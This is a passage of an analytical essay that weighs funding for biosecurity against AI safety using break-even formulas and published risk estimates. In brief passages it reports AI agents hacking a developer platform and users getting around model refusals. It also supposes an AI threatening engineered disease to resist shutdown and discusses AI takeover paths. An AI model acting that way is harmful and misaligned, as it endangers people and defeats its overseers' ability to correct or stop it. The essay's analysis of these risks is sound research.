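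Cleaner buildings would give people safe places to eat and sleep. The team wants to test filtration and ultraviolet light, and to write a guide that ordinary people could use to protect a building within two weeks. It estimates that this would cost $5–10 million a year. Detection would mean constantly looking for unfamiliar pathogens, to recognise any new one at least a month before most of the world would catch it. That might cost up to about $100 million a year.

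The first three pillars might together cost less than $1 billion by the end of 2027. That total depends on buying 30 million respirators for $500 million, or about $17 each, and the plan gives a current price of $20 to $80. Some overseas manufacturers say they can make them for under $5, so the target may be realistic. But the $500 million would buy respirators only for the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. At the same cost per person, respirators for the whole world would cost roughly $12 billion.

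Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Snyder-Beattie for 80,000 Hours, said the team thought the full plan could cut the risk by at least half. Suppose, generously, that $1 billion achieves this and lowers b from 2% to 1%. With p at 25%, humanity's chance of surviving both risks rises by 0.75 points after the survival discount. To match that gain, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower p by about 0.77 points, from 25% to 24.2%. If halving the risk takes $12 billion instead, each billion spent on AI safety would need to lower p by only about 0.06 points.

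Kwa's baseline assumes that doubling the field's spending removes about a tenth of the risk. Since the field already spends $1.85 billion a year, another $1 billion would lower p by roughly 0.9 percentage points if donors spread it over two years and 1.6 points if they spent it in one. On Cotra's estimates of risk, AI safety would do slightly more good than the biosecurity plan with two-year spending and about twice as much with one-year spending, even with generous assumptions about the plan.

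These figures are averages over a billion dollars, and a donor's next dollar could do much better or worse. A small grant that persuades a government to buy respirators might do far more good per dollar than the average. Buying the last million respirators might do less, if the first 29 million already protect enough people to keep essential services running.

### What published models assume

Economists and biosecurity researchers have modelled the effect of spending, but the size of that effect is an assumption in each model. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending about $250 billion over a century to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. They took a World Bank estimate that such improvements would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, and also assumed a 20% cut in deaths from biological attacks. They assumed existential risk would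 fall by only 1%, because an attacker trying to cause an existential catastrophe would probably plan around medical defences.

That is 0.004% of existential biological risk per billion dollars. Halving the risk for $1 billion would be 12,500 times as effective. Snyder-Beattie co-wrote the paper and leads the newer plan, but the two estimates need not conflict. The paper was deliberately conservative and considered general health systems, while the plan pays for equipment chosen for the worst pandemics. Still, r can't be estimated precisely when reasonable assumptions about what money achieves can differ by a factor of 12,500.

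Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, makes similar assumptions about AI. In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With US GDP at about $29 trillion, the first $1 billion would remove roughly 0.0012% of AI risk.

Dividing 0.004% by 0.0012% gives an r of about 3.3 on the fixed-share scale, and a break-even point of about 10% when b is 1 in 30. This is close to the budget-based results but doesn't independently support them, because neither model measured what the money would do. Combining Jones's assumption with the four-pillar estimate would put biosecurity ahead by a factor of about 2,500 on Cotra's figures.

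Jones ran 10 million simulations to account for the uncertainty. The share of the risk that could be removed ranged from 0 to 100%, and spending a year's GDP would remove between 0 and 99% of that share. When Jones counted only people alive today, the best amount to spend on AI risk was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was low and the spending ineffective.

### What AI safety money buys

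The case for AI safety has grown stronger. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the Coefficient Giving letter that better AI systems had made experimental safety research more tractable by early 2025. Technical work had previously lacked useful approaches, but its main constraints then became money and talent. Coefficient responded with more than 200 technical grants that year. If each doubling of AI safety resources now achieved twice as much as before and biosecurity stayed the same, r would fall from 5.4 to 2.7 and the break-even point from 18% to 9%.

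The grants have also become much larger. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new alignment research organisation. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Redwood was one of two main organisations OpenAI turned to after AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July. Redwood needed people with the right experience before the hack, and earlier grants had helped to pay for them.

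Money can now buy research from AI systems as well as people. AI agents did some alignment research in 2026, and Coefficient encourages its grantees to consider larger budgets for computing power. Spending on agents could slow the usual fall in returns, because a laboratory can add agents much sooner than it can train researchers. Agents may also help biosecurity by designing equipment or analysing samples, but somebody still has to manufacture the respirators and collect the samples. If agents speed up alignment research more than biosecurity work, r will fall.

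AI safety may already have more money than its funders can spend well. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field within several years, but too few people can find and assess projects for them. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would usually go unspent for another year without that person.

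One commenter, who had made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted this and named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million. The reply was that good organisations can lack money because they want funders other than Coefficient, because their uses for more money fall below Coefficient's standard, or because they are waiting for a grantmaker to have time for them.

If the post is right, r is higher for money than for some kinds of labour. A donor who adds to unspent AI safety money achieves little for now and might do better by funding a biosecurity project that is ready to start. Someone who could be an excellent AI grantmaker has reason to stay in AI safety, because they would put other people's money to use. This weakens Cotra's advice for some of the generalists it addresses, though biosecurity also needs people who can start and run organisations.

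### Work that might not reduce risk

All these figures assume that extra work lowers risk, which is not certain in either field. Safety research can speed up AI development by making systems more useful, and grants can strengthen companies that later increase the risk. A commenter on the recruitment post argued that Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looks fairly terrible in hindsight.

The case for biosecurity is also uncertain. Masks did not stop Covid-19, and the four-pillar plan depends on people wearing respirators properly. Snyder-Beattie attributes that failure partly to a shortage of good masks and partly to the disease not being deadly enough to make people take every precaution. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested the plan in a pandemic severe enough to threaten civilisation. Some research meant to prepare for pandemics also adds risk, because a laboratory accident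 could start an outbreak.

Even moderate doubts about whether a project helps can change r a great deal. Suppose an AI project has a 60% chance of lowering the log-odds of catastrophe by some amount and a 40% chance of raising them by the same amount. Its expected effect is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to help. A donor who thinks this about AI safety work as a whole, but has no such doubts about biosecurity, should multiply r by five. Coefficient's r of 5.4 then becomes 27, and the break-even probability rises from 18% to 90%. If the donor instead has these doubts about biosecurity and none about AI safety, r falls to 1.1 and the break-even probability to 3.6%.

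## Corrections for timing, overlap and unequal stakes

The break-even points so far assume that both risks run over the same century, that biosecurity work does nothing to reduce AI risk, and that the two catastrophes are equally bad. None of these assumptions is quite true. The timing assumption matters most, because dropping it can cut the break-even point tenfold.

Most figures below start from the fixed-share result of 9.4%, with b at 1 in 30 and r at 3.

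### The years before advanced AI

Ord's 1 in 30 estimate of pandemic risk covers a hundred years, but AI far more capable than humans may arrive long before that period ends. The comparison may then need to include only the pandemic risk before it arrives. If the AI is misaligned and ends humanity's prospects, later pandemics can't add to the loss. If it is aligned, it may be able to prevent them.

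Suppose advanced AI arrives in ten years and the biological risk is the same every year. A 1 in 30 risk over a century leaves a 96.67% chance of escaping disaster. The chance for one decade is the tenth root of that, 99.66%, so the decade's risk is about 0.34%. With r at 3, the break-even point falls from 9.4% to 1.0%. The value of p stays the same, because the danger from AI comes when it arrives.

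Someone who is unsure of the arrival date can use the average wait, since the risk before arrival is nearly proportional to the wait. An even chance of a ten-year or a fifty-year wait gives the same break-even point, about 3%, as a wait known to be thirty years.

These figures assume that biosecurity work starts protecting people at once. A project that takes five years protects people only during the second half of a ten-year wait, which halves the break-even point again, to 0.5%. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that he hoped to carry out the four-pillar plan in about two and a half years, partly because AI might help people create biological weapons sooner. AI safety research also loses value if it takes too long.

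Estimates that already allow for early AI don't need this correction. When Eli Lifland asked whether the 1–3% estimate for biology took timelines into account, Ajeya Cotra replied that it did, and that Snyder-Beattie expected superintelligence about as soon as Cotra did. If that means roughly ten years, a total risk of 2% is about 0.2% a year, six times the yearly average in Ord's estimate.

### Dickens on AI and biological risk

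In *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), Michael Dickens gives a reason to expect such an increase. He argues that AI will speed up biology as a whole. He is responding to people who want superintelligent AI soon because it could protect humanity from other extinction risks, above all engineered disease. Companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around the refusals, and at least one developer will probably fail to make its model safe. Even if every model refused perfectly, general progress in biology would bring humanity closer to knowing how to make a pathogen that kills everyone, and a malicious scientist could then use that knowledge without help from AI.

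Dickens thinks humanity has roughly no ability to do this at present, but would probably develop it within a hundred years even without AI. If AI packs a century of progress into a decade, that ability emerges by 2036. In the break-even calculation, this makes each year ten times as dangerous, so the whole 1 in 30 risk falls within the ten-year wait and the break-even point returns to 9.4%. Dickens leaves open whether a century's worth of research would carry as much risk if AI did it instead of humans, since AI scientists might be safer. But governments would have much less time to respond to each new danger.

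If the present risk is close to zero, assuming equal risk every year overstates the value of biosecurity in the scenario where AI does not speed up biology. If the yearly risk instead rose steadily from zero over the century, only about 1% of the total would fall in the first ten years, and the break-even point for a ten-year wait would be about 0.1%.

With r at 3 and an equal risk every year before advanced AI arrives, the break-even points are:

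| Years until advanced AI | Yearly risk unchanged | Doubled | Five times as high | Ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 9.4% | 17% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 9.4% | 21% | 36% |

One commenter objected that Dickens assumes faster progress in biology but not in the means of managing it. In computer security, the commenter argued, defenders with even a short lead can use a powerful model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers reach them. Another commenter replied that nobody knows whether defence has this advantage in biology, and that governments had mostly failed to invest in it after Covid-19. A third accepted most of Dickens's analysis but thought developers could steer AI towards monitoring and defence, which might gain a lot of time. None of these comments refutes Dickens's claim that the risk rises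 from zero to something above zero, but the calculation requires the size of that risk, which depends on the defenders.

Dickens also doubts that aligned AI could end biological risk while humans remain in charge, because people who are free to use advanced biology could also misuse it. If AI arrived in ten years and only halved the yearly risk from then on, the remaining risk over the rest of the century would still count, and the break-even point would be 5.3% rather than 1.0%.

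The post adds that the biological danger is lowest where the danger of AI takeover is highest. If AI goes quickly from speeding up research to controlling everything, people have little time either to make a terrible pathogen or to solve alignment. This pattern slightly favours biosecurity. Suppose a fast transition, with a p of 50% and a b of 1%, is as likely as a slow one, with a p of 10% and a b of 5%. Biosecurity then breaks even at an r of 11.8. Using the average p and b, 30% and 3%, would give 13.9, because the averages don't reflect that most of the biological risk is in the worlds most likely to survive AI.

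### Evidence that AI changes biological risk

Nobody can measure how AI affects the chance of an existential pandemic. The available evidence is about smaller outbreaks and people's laboratory skills.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) collected predictions from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of experts on a virology troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts imply a fivefold increase in risk, which would put the break-even point for a ten-year wait at 4.9%.

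The experts also thought that policy could reverse most of such an increase. Their median forecast was 1.25% for a scenario where AI had given half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The United States had no such legal requirement in early 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* President Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's rule for federally funded research, and the deadline for a replacement had passed.

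A randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site points the other way. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of molecular biology tasks, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result. The median prediction was 27% with AI and 12% without. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

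They also asked about a more worrying trial result, in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. The median forecast would then be 0.7%, roughly double. Forecasters evidently think that attackers lack more than laboratory skill. With a doubled risk and a ten-year wait, the break-even point is 2.0%.

The trial used models from summer 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. Novices may also have failed because they lacked hands-on laboratory skill rather than information. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both internet-only novices and experts on computer-based biology tasks.

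Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were more concerned about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. One noted that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to know whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, so a lack of motive may matter more.

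The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security specialists in 2026 for *AI and the future of national security*. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. Their main concern was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled people and states. The same article describes five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which Anthropic disrupted uses of its models that could have supported such weapons. Anthropic took these cases as evidence that state actors of concern were doing research with both peaceful and harmful uses and routinely got around its access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat from its models.

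AI can also help defend against biological threats. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures.

The forecasts can reasonably be read as showing a two- to fivefold increase in the risk of large outbreaks. If existential risk rose by the same factor, the break-even point for a ten-year wait would be between 2% and 5%. That is a big assumption, and the forecasters disagree even about ordinary outbreaks. Before the trial results, the middle half of their estimates for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

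### Pandemic defences that also hinder AI

Biosecurity work might lower p as well as b. An AI system cannot catch a disease, so it could use one against humanity without endangering itself. Rob Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that even threatening to do so would give it a strong position against people trying to shut it down. Snyder-Beattie thought good defences could provide "deterrence by denial", making such weapons less appealing to an AI because they would be less likely to work.

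Let c be the share of AI risk that runs through engineered disease. Suppose a unit of AI safety work removes a share k of p. A unit of biosecurity work removes r × k of b, and the same share of the part of p that runs through disease. After dividing everything by k, biosecurity does more good when

r × b × (1 − p) + r × c × p × (1 − b) > p × (1 − b).

The middle term is the new one. Rearranging gives

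p/(1 − p) < r × [b/(1 − b)] ÷ (1 − r × c).

With b at 1 in 30, the break-even points are:

| Share of AI risk through disease (c) | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% | 9.4% | 16% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 11% | 21% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 13% | 30% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 21% | Biosecurity ahead at every p |

When c reaches 1/r, the break-even point disappears, because biosecurity work then lowers AI risk by at least as much as AI safety work does and also reduces the risk from ordinary pandemics. Someone who thought disease was the only way an AI could soon kill everyone would put c near 100% and prefer biosecurity at any r above 1.

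Ajeya Cotra doubted that leaving out this overlap skewed the comparison enormously, because biological weapons are only one path to takeover. The formula suggests that the effect could still be large. At the midpoints of Cotra's estimates (p = 25% and b = 2%), biosecurity needs an r of 16 to break even under the fixed-share rule, but only 6 if a tenth of AI risk comes through disease. The required r falls this much because a tenth of 25% is 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the entire 2% biological risk.

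Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend if an AI blocked from using disease would try something else. A system capable of taking over the world might have several ways to do it, and blocking one prevents a takeover only if the others would have failed. Deterrence is especially weak here, since an AI that gives up on disease may turn to its next-best plan. Defences built for ordinary outbreaks may also work less well against an opponent that studies them and attacks again.

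The right value of c is therefore smaller than the share of takeover scenarios that involve disease. Suppose 30% of them do, defences are half as effective against a pandemic caused by an AI as against other pandemics, and the AI would lack a good alternative a third of the time. Multiplying these gives a c of 5%, and the break-even point at an r of 3 rises only from 9.4% to 11%.

Some AI safety work also lowers biological risk, for example by making models harder to misuse. Suppose a share d of biological risk comes from misuse that AI safety work reduces by the same proportion as it reduces p. Then r − d replaces the r in front of the odds of a biological catastrophe. With r at 3 and d at one half, the break-even point is 7.9% if c is zero and 11% if c is 10%. This second overlap partly cancels the first, but it matters less for a grant that pays only for research on misalignment.

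### How bad each catastrophe would be

Let s be the loss from a biological catastrophe divided by the loss from an AI catastrophe. For small risks, the break-even probability is roughly r × s × b. If r is 3 and b is 1 in 30, this probability is 10% when the losses are equal and 5% when the biological loss is half as large.

In a reply to Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), William MacAskill gives two reasons why the losses from an AI catastrophe and a pandemic might differ. He thinks AI would spread to the stars in essentially every world where it disempowers humanity, so AI safety affects who guides the long-term future, not whether there is one. He also thinks that if a pandemic wiped out humanity, technologically capable life would probably evolve again while Earth was still habitable. He puts the chance that an event by 2100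 permanently stops Earth-originating life from reaching the stars at below 1%, and the chance that one meaningfully affects the long-term value of its civilisation at above 50%.

These reasons can raise or lower s. Suppose capable life has a 70% chance of evolving again and would build a future as good as ours. Human extinction from a pandemic then destroys 30% of the future's value. If an AI takeover destroys all of it, s is 0.3 and the break-even point is 3%. But if a future run by AI would be half as good as ours, a takeover loses only half the value, so s is 0.6 and the break-even point is 6%. If a future run by AI would be worse than nothing, s falls below 0.3.

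For people who care mainly about those alive today, s could be well above 1. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not, and perhaps 80% likely, that the human species would survive past 2100 after losing power to AI. Keeping a few humans alive would take an AI almost no resources, so even a slight motive might be enough. If there is an 80% chance that nearly everyone lives and a 20% chance that nearly everyone dies, the fixed-share break-even point rises to about 47%. But MacAskill's estimate is only for the survival of the species, which is a much weaker condition than nearly everyone living, and one commenter saw compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result of disempowerment.

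In his objection to Cotra, Lifland argued that besides making a surviving civilisation better, AI work might prevent coups or extreme concentrations of power, or reduce the risk of vast suffering. He also appealed to a general rule of working on whatever will most determine the future, especially if it may arrive soon.

If these other benefits are worth as much as the reduction in takeover risk, an AI grant does twice as much good and r should be halved. At an r of 3, the break-even point falls from 9.4% to 4.9%. If they are worth four times as much, it falls to 2.0%.

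Cotra answers that most generalists in AI work on takeover or ordinary misuse, which is a good answer for those people. A project gets no credit for preventing coups merely because it is about AI. Lifland's general rule, like Campos's argument, accounts only for importance and leaves out how much other people are already doing.

The objection is stronger for someone free to choose any AI project. MacAskill estimated that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour as work on AI-enabled concentration of power. Respondents to his survey at a meeting on existential security in February 2026 ranked concentration of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth as areas for a highly capable person to work in. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably unrepresentative. If they were right, the best alternative to biosecurity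 might be work on concentration of power, which p does not measure.

Hutchinson is less sure that such work has lasting effects, because the effects of most actions fade over years or centuries, whereas avoiding extinction seems a clear way to affect the distant future. A commenter replied that avoiding extinction has a lasting effect only if later risks become very low. If settling space makes them low, it might preserve values and institutions as well as people. If the commenter is right, Lifland's additional benefits deserve nearly full weight.

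The corrections compound. For small risks, the break-even point is roughly r × s × b ÷ (1 − r × c), where b covers only the years that count. Take an r of 3 throughout:

- With advanced AI in ten years, no increase in biological risk, no overlap and an s of 0.3, it is about 0.3%.
- With the same wait, a fivefold increase, a c of 10% and an s of 0.5, it is about 3.6%.
- With a wait of twenty years, a tenfold increase, a c of 10% and equal losses, the exact formula gives 23%.

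### Whether a pandemic can be existential

Thorstad doubts that pandemics can end humanity's prospects, and if they cannot, all of these results shrink towards zero. Snyder-Beattie's reply gave only one example of how they could, mirror life.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie said he thought that releasing mirror bacteria tomorrow would have more than a 10% chance of being catastrophic, though not necessarily more than 80%. He had previously put the chance of extinction from them at 1–2%. Scientists then turned against building them, which he thought had cut the risk by a factor of two to four, perhaps to 0.25%. That is the most optimistic figure in the range those factors give, which runs from 0.25% to 1%.

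At 0.25%, mirror life would make up between a twelfth and a quarter of his overall estimate of 1–3%. Most of the estimate must come from other dangers, such as state weapons programmes, and the reply to Thorstad does not defend that part. The fall in the estimate suggests that the risk can be reduced, but it also leaves less risk for the next grant to remove.

Mirror life also shows how much the comparison depends on timing. *Biological risk from the mirror world* estimates that creating mirror life would take a decade even with a massive effort, and that it is decades away on the present course, leaving aside any acceleration from AI. If advanced AI arrives within ten years and does not greatly speed up biology first, most of the risk from mirror life, the clearest example of an existential biological risk, would come after advanced AI.

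Some sceptics have moved part of the way. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* describes how a technical report filled in the details of a scenario in which mirror bacteria could cause a global catastrophe, something the writer had previously doubted. But a global catastrophe need not be existential. Hutchinson thinks humanity is fairly resilient even to shocks that kill the vast majority of people. Snyder-Beattie compares civilisation to a bicycle, which needs momentum to stay up, and thinks it might be very hard to rebuild after a collapse. Past pandemics cannot settle this, because none has come close to destroying civilisation worldwide. Forecasters with strong records were also more sceptical than specialists about biological extinction, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

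A donor who is unsure whether Snyder-Beattie or Thorstad is right can average their values of b, weighted by confidence in each, because the value of biosecurity work is nearly proportional to b when b is small. Suppose Snyder-Beattie's view implies a b of 2% and Thorstad's a b of 0.02%, with r at 3 in both cases. The break-even point is 5.8% for a donor who fully accepts the higher figure and 0.06% for one who fully accepts the lower. At even odds between them, it is 3.0%. For a donor who is 90% confident in the lower figure, it is 0.65%, about eleven times the break-even point for someone who fully accepts that figure.

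## Where published estimates fall

A fair comparison takes p and b from the same source, for the same years and the same definition of catastrophe. For example, a survey of AI forecasts by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute lists a 5% estimate from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. Dividing that by Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, which covers the period to about 2120, gives 1.5, the r at which biosecurity would match AI safety under the log-odds rule. But if pandemic risk is the same every year, only about 1.7 percentage points of it fall in the first fifty years, and the required r doubles to 3.0.

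Combining one source's estimate for AI with another's for pandemics is worse, because the result reflects neither source's beliefs. In 2022, a group of skilled forecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.38% from AI and 0.012% from pandemics. With Ord's figure for AI and theirs for pandemics, biosecurity would have to be more than 800 times as effective as AI safety work to do as much good. With their figure for AI and Ord's for pandemics, biosecurity would do more good even if it were only one-eighth as effective.

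For a source's estimates of p and b, the break-even r is p/b under the log-odds rule, the odds of p divided by the odds of b under the fixed-share rule, and (1 − b)/(1 − p) under the percentage-point rule. AI safety leads if the true r is below the break-even value, and biosecurity leads if it is above.

### Ord's two figures

Ord estimates the probability of existential catastrophe over a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, using the same definition of existential catastrophe for both. At these probabilities, AI safety work does more than pandemic prevention unless r exceeds 3.0 under the log-odds rule, 3.2 under the fixed-share rule or 1.07 under the percentage-point rule.

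In an interview about *The Precipice*, Ord split his AI figure into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Both are judgments about technology that did not yet exist. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) explains that nobody knew what form a very powerful system would take, when it would arrive, how quickly it would advance or how its values might differ from ours. Ord's total for all existential risks was about 1 in 6, so AI accounted for more than half of the total.

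The pandemic figure is also an overall judgment, and it has attracted more criticism. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* argues that Ord does not give enough support for either his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics or his much smaller 1 in 10,000 estimate for natural ones. If the engineered pandemic figure were 1 in 300 and the AI figure stayed the same, the required r would be 30.

Ord presents the numbers only as a guide to the right order of magnitude, and thinks it quite possible that they are off by a factor of three. If both are too high by that factor, the required r stays at 3. It rises to 27 if the AI risk is 30% and the pandemic risk is 1 in 90, and falls to 1/3 if the AI risk is 1 in 30 and the pandemic risk is 10%, an 81-fold difference between the two cases.

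It is also unclear how much of the 1 in 10 belongs in p. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. He concentrates on a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a slow slide into a future run by AI, and deliberate misuse. According to the post, his estimate may or may not include these. If half of the 1 in 10 came from misuse and other dangers outside the definition of p, the required r would fall to 1.5.

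Ord writes in *The Precipice* that his estimates allow for people taking the risks more seriously as they grow, and that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. The estimates are therefore suitable for decisions about marginal work, but they can't be combined with a forecast of what happens if nobody acts.

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of his estimates had moved far. Climate risk was down, nuclear risk was up, and pandemics and AI had seen both good and bad developments. On pandemics, he said Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions, and governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next one. But scientists had produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, and Ord was excited about cleaner indoor air and sequencing that can detect unfamiliar pathogens. On AI,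 he thought the race between large companies was bad and the new interest from governments was good.

One of Ord's more reassuring points about AI is out of date. In early 2024 the leading systems were language models, which are not inherently agents, so the scenario at the centre of his book did not directly apply to them. Ord expected that people would be able to build powerful agents from these models, and they have. He also thought that language models might level off near the best human performance without some new approach. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents working together had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Someone who held Ord's views in 2024 now has some reason to raise p, though AI's effect on biology is a reason to raise b as well.

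### The Oxford survey of 2008

An earlier pair of estimates comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's survey of experts at a conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from superintelligent AI, and Williams gives the corresponding total for pandemics as 2.05%. The required r is therefore 2.4 under the log-odds rule. Thorstad reports a median of 19% for extinction from any cause, which is close to Ord's total of 1 in 6.

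This agreement only weakly confirms Ord's figures. The survey was informal, and its respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes. Its estimates were for extinction, which is narrower than the existential catastrophe Ord estimated. Ord also worked at the institute that ran the survey when he wrote his book, so the two sources may agree partly because the people involved had been talking to one another for years.

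### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected a much larger set of estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records of forecasting questions that resolve within a couple of years. Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged written arguments in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, they rewarded participants on the longer-run questions for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

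The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. By 2100, the median superforecaster put the chance of this at 0.38% from AI and about 0.01% from engineered pathogens. Natural pathogens bring the biological total to 0.012%. The median AI expert gave 3% for AI, and the median biorisk expert gave 1% for engineered pathogens, or 1.01% with natural ones. The log-odds rule requires an r of 32 for the superforecasters and 3.0 for the experts.

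These pairs are harder to compare than they look. The 3% comes from 29 AI specialists and the 1% from seven specialists in biological risk, so no single expert may have held both views. The organisers also kept questions about extinction from biological risks out of the main tournament, in case discussing them spread dangerous ideas. Participants answered those questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons.

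The required r changes when the AI and biological estimates come from more closely matched respondents. Hadshar reports a median estimate for AI extinction of 0.225% among superforecasters who completed the later survey and 2% among AI experts who completed it. Combined with the biological estimates from that survey, these give a required r of 19 for superforecasters and 2.0 for experts. The biological estimates were unstable too. According to Williams, the superforecasters' estimates for extinction from natural and from engineered pathogens were each about ten times higher before the tournament than after it. With those earlier estimates and 0.38% for AI, the required r would be about 3.

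The definition of catastrophe makes a similar difference. The organisers also asked about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave nearly equal probabilities for the two dangers, 2.13% for AI and 1.8% for natural and engineered pathogens together. They evidently believed that a pandemic could kill that many people but would almost certainly leave survivors. Experts gave 12% for AI and 3.85% for pathogens.

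Existential catastrophe falls between these two questions because it includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. Suppose one in ten of the catastrophes that stop short of extinction are permanent. If we treat the medians as one person's views, the superforecasters' p becomes 0.56% and their b becomes 0.19%, so their required r falls from 32 to 2.9. The experts' required r stays at 3.0. If only one in a hundred is permanent, the superforecasters' required r is 13.

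That adjustment omits AI outcomes that would be existential but fall outside both questions, such as an AI system taking permanent control without killing a tenth of humanity. Adding half a percentage point for such outcomes would raise the superforecasters' required r from 2.9 to 5.5. The organisers did not ask how often a catastrophe is permanent, yet the answer matters as much to this comparison as the answers they collected.

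### The pairs side by side

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimates were 1.9% for AI and 0.17% for a biological catastrophe that kills more than 95% of people, both by 2100. Ajeya Cotra's 2025 ranges have midpoints of 25% for AI and 2% for biology.

| Source | p | b | p ÷ b, the r required under log-odds | r required under fixed share | r required under fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
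| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.012% | 32 | 32 | 1.00 |
| Metaculus | 1.9% | 0.17% | 11 | 11 | 1.02 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 3% | 1.01% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 5% | 2.05% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.03 |
| *The Precipice*, 2020 | 10% | 3.3% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.07 |
| Cotra, 2025 (midpoints) | 25% | 2% | 12.5 | 16 | 1.31 |

The last column looks encouraging for biosecurity because it doesn't show the sizes of the risks. On the superforecasters' estimates, biosecurity breaks even if it removes as many percentage points of risk as AI safety work does, but the whole biological risk is only 0.012 points. A programme that cut AI risk by 0.02 points, about a twentieth of that risk, would do more than eliminating pandemic risk.

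The budgets of Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund suggested an r of about 5.5, if doubling a field's resources is equally effective in both fields. At that r, under either of the first two rules, biosecurity leads on the figures from Ord, the Oxford conference and the tournament's experts, while AI safety leads on those from the superforecasters, Metaculus and Cotra. AI safety therefore leads on both the lowest and the highest estimates of AI risk, and biosecurity leads on the estimates in between.

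This pattern arises because b varies as well as p. Cotra's p is two and a half times Ord's, but Cotra's b is lower. The superforecasters' p and b are both lower than Ord's, but b is lower by far more. The pattern is not a general law, and six sources are too few to establish one.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since studied the two dangers separately. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel whose forecasts include AI progress and AI's overall effect on society by 2040. The institute's 2025 biosecurity study covered epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. A ratio of the two studies' estimates would compare different people's views about different years and very different outcomes, so it could not serve as a seventh row in the table.

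### Why doubting AI risk may not help biosecurity

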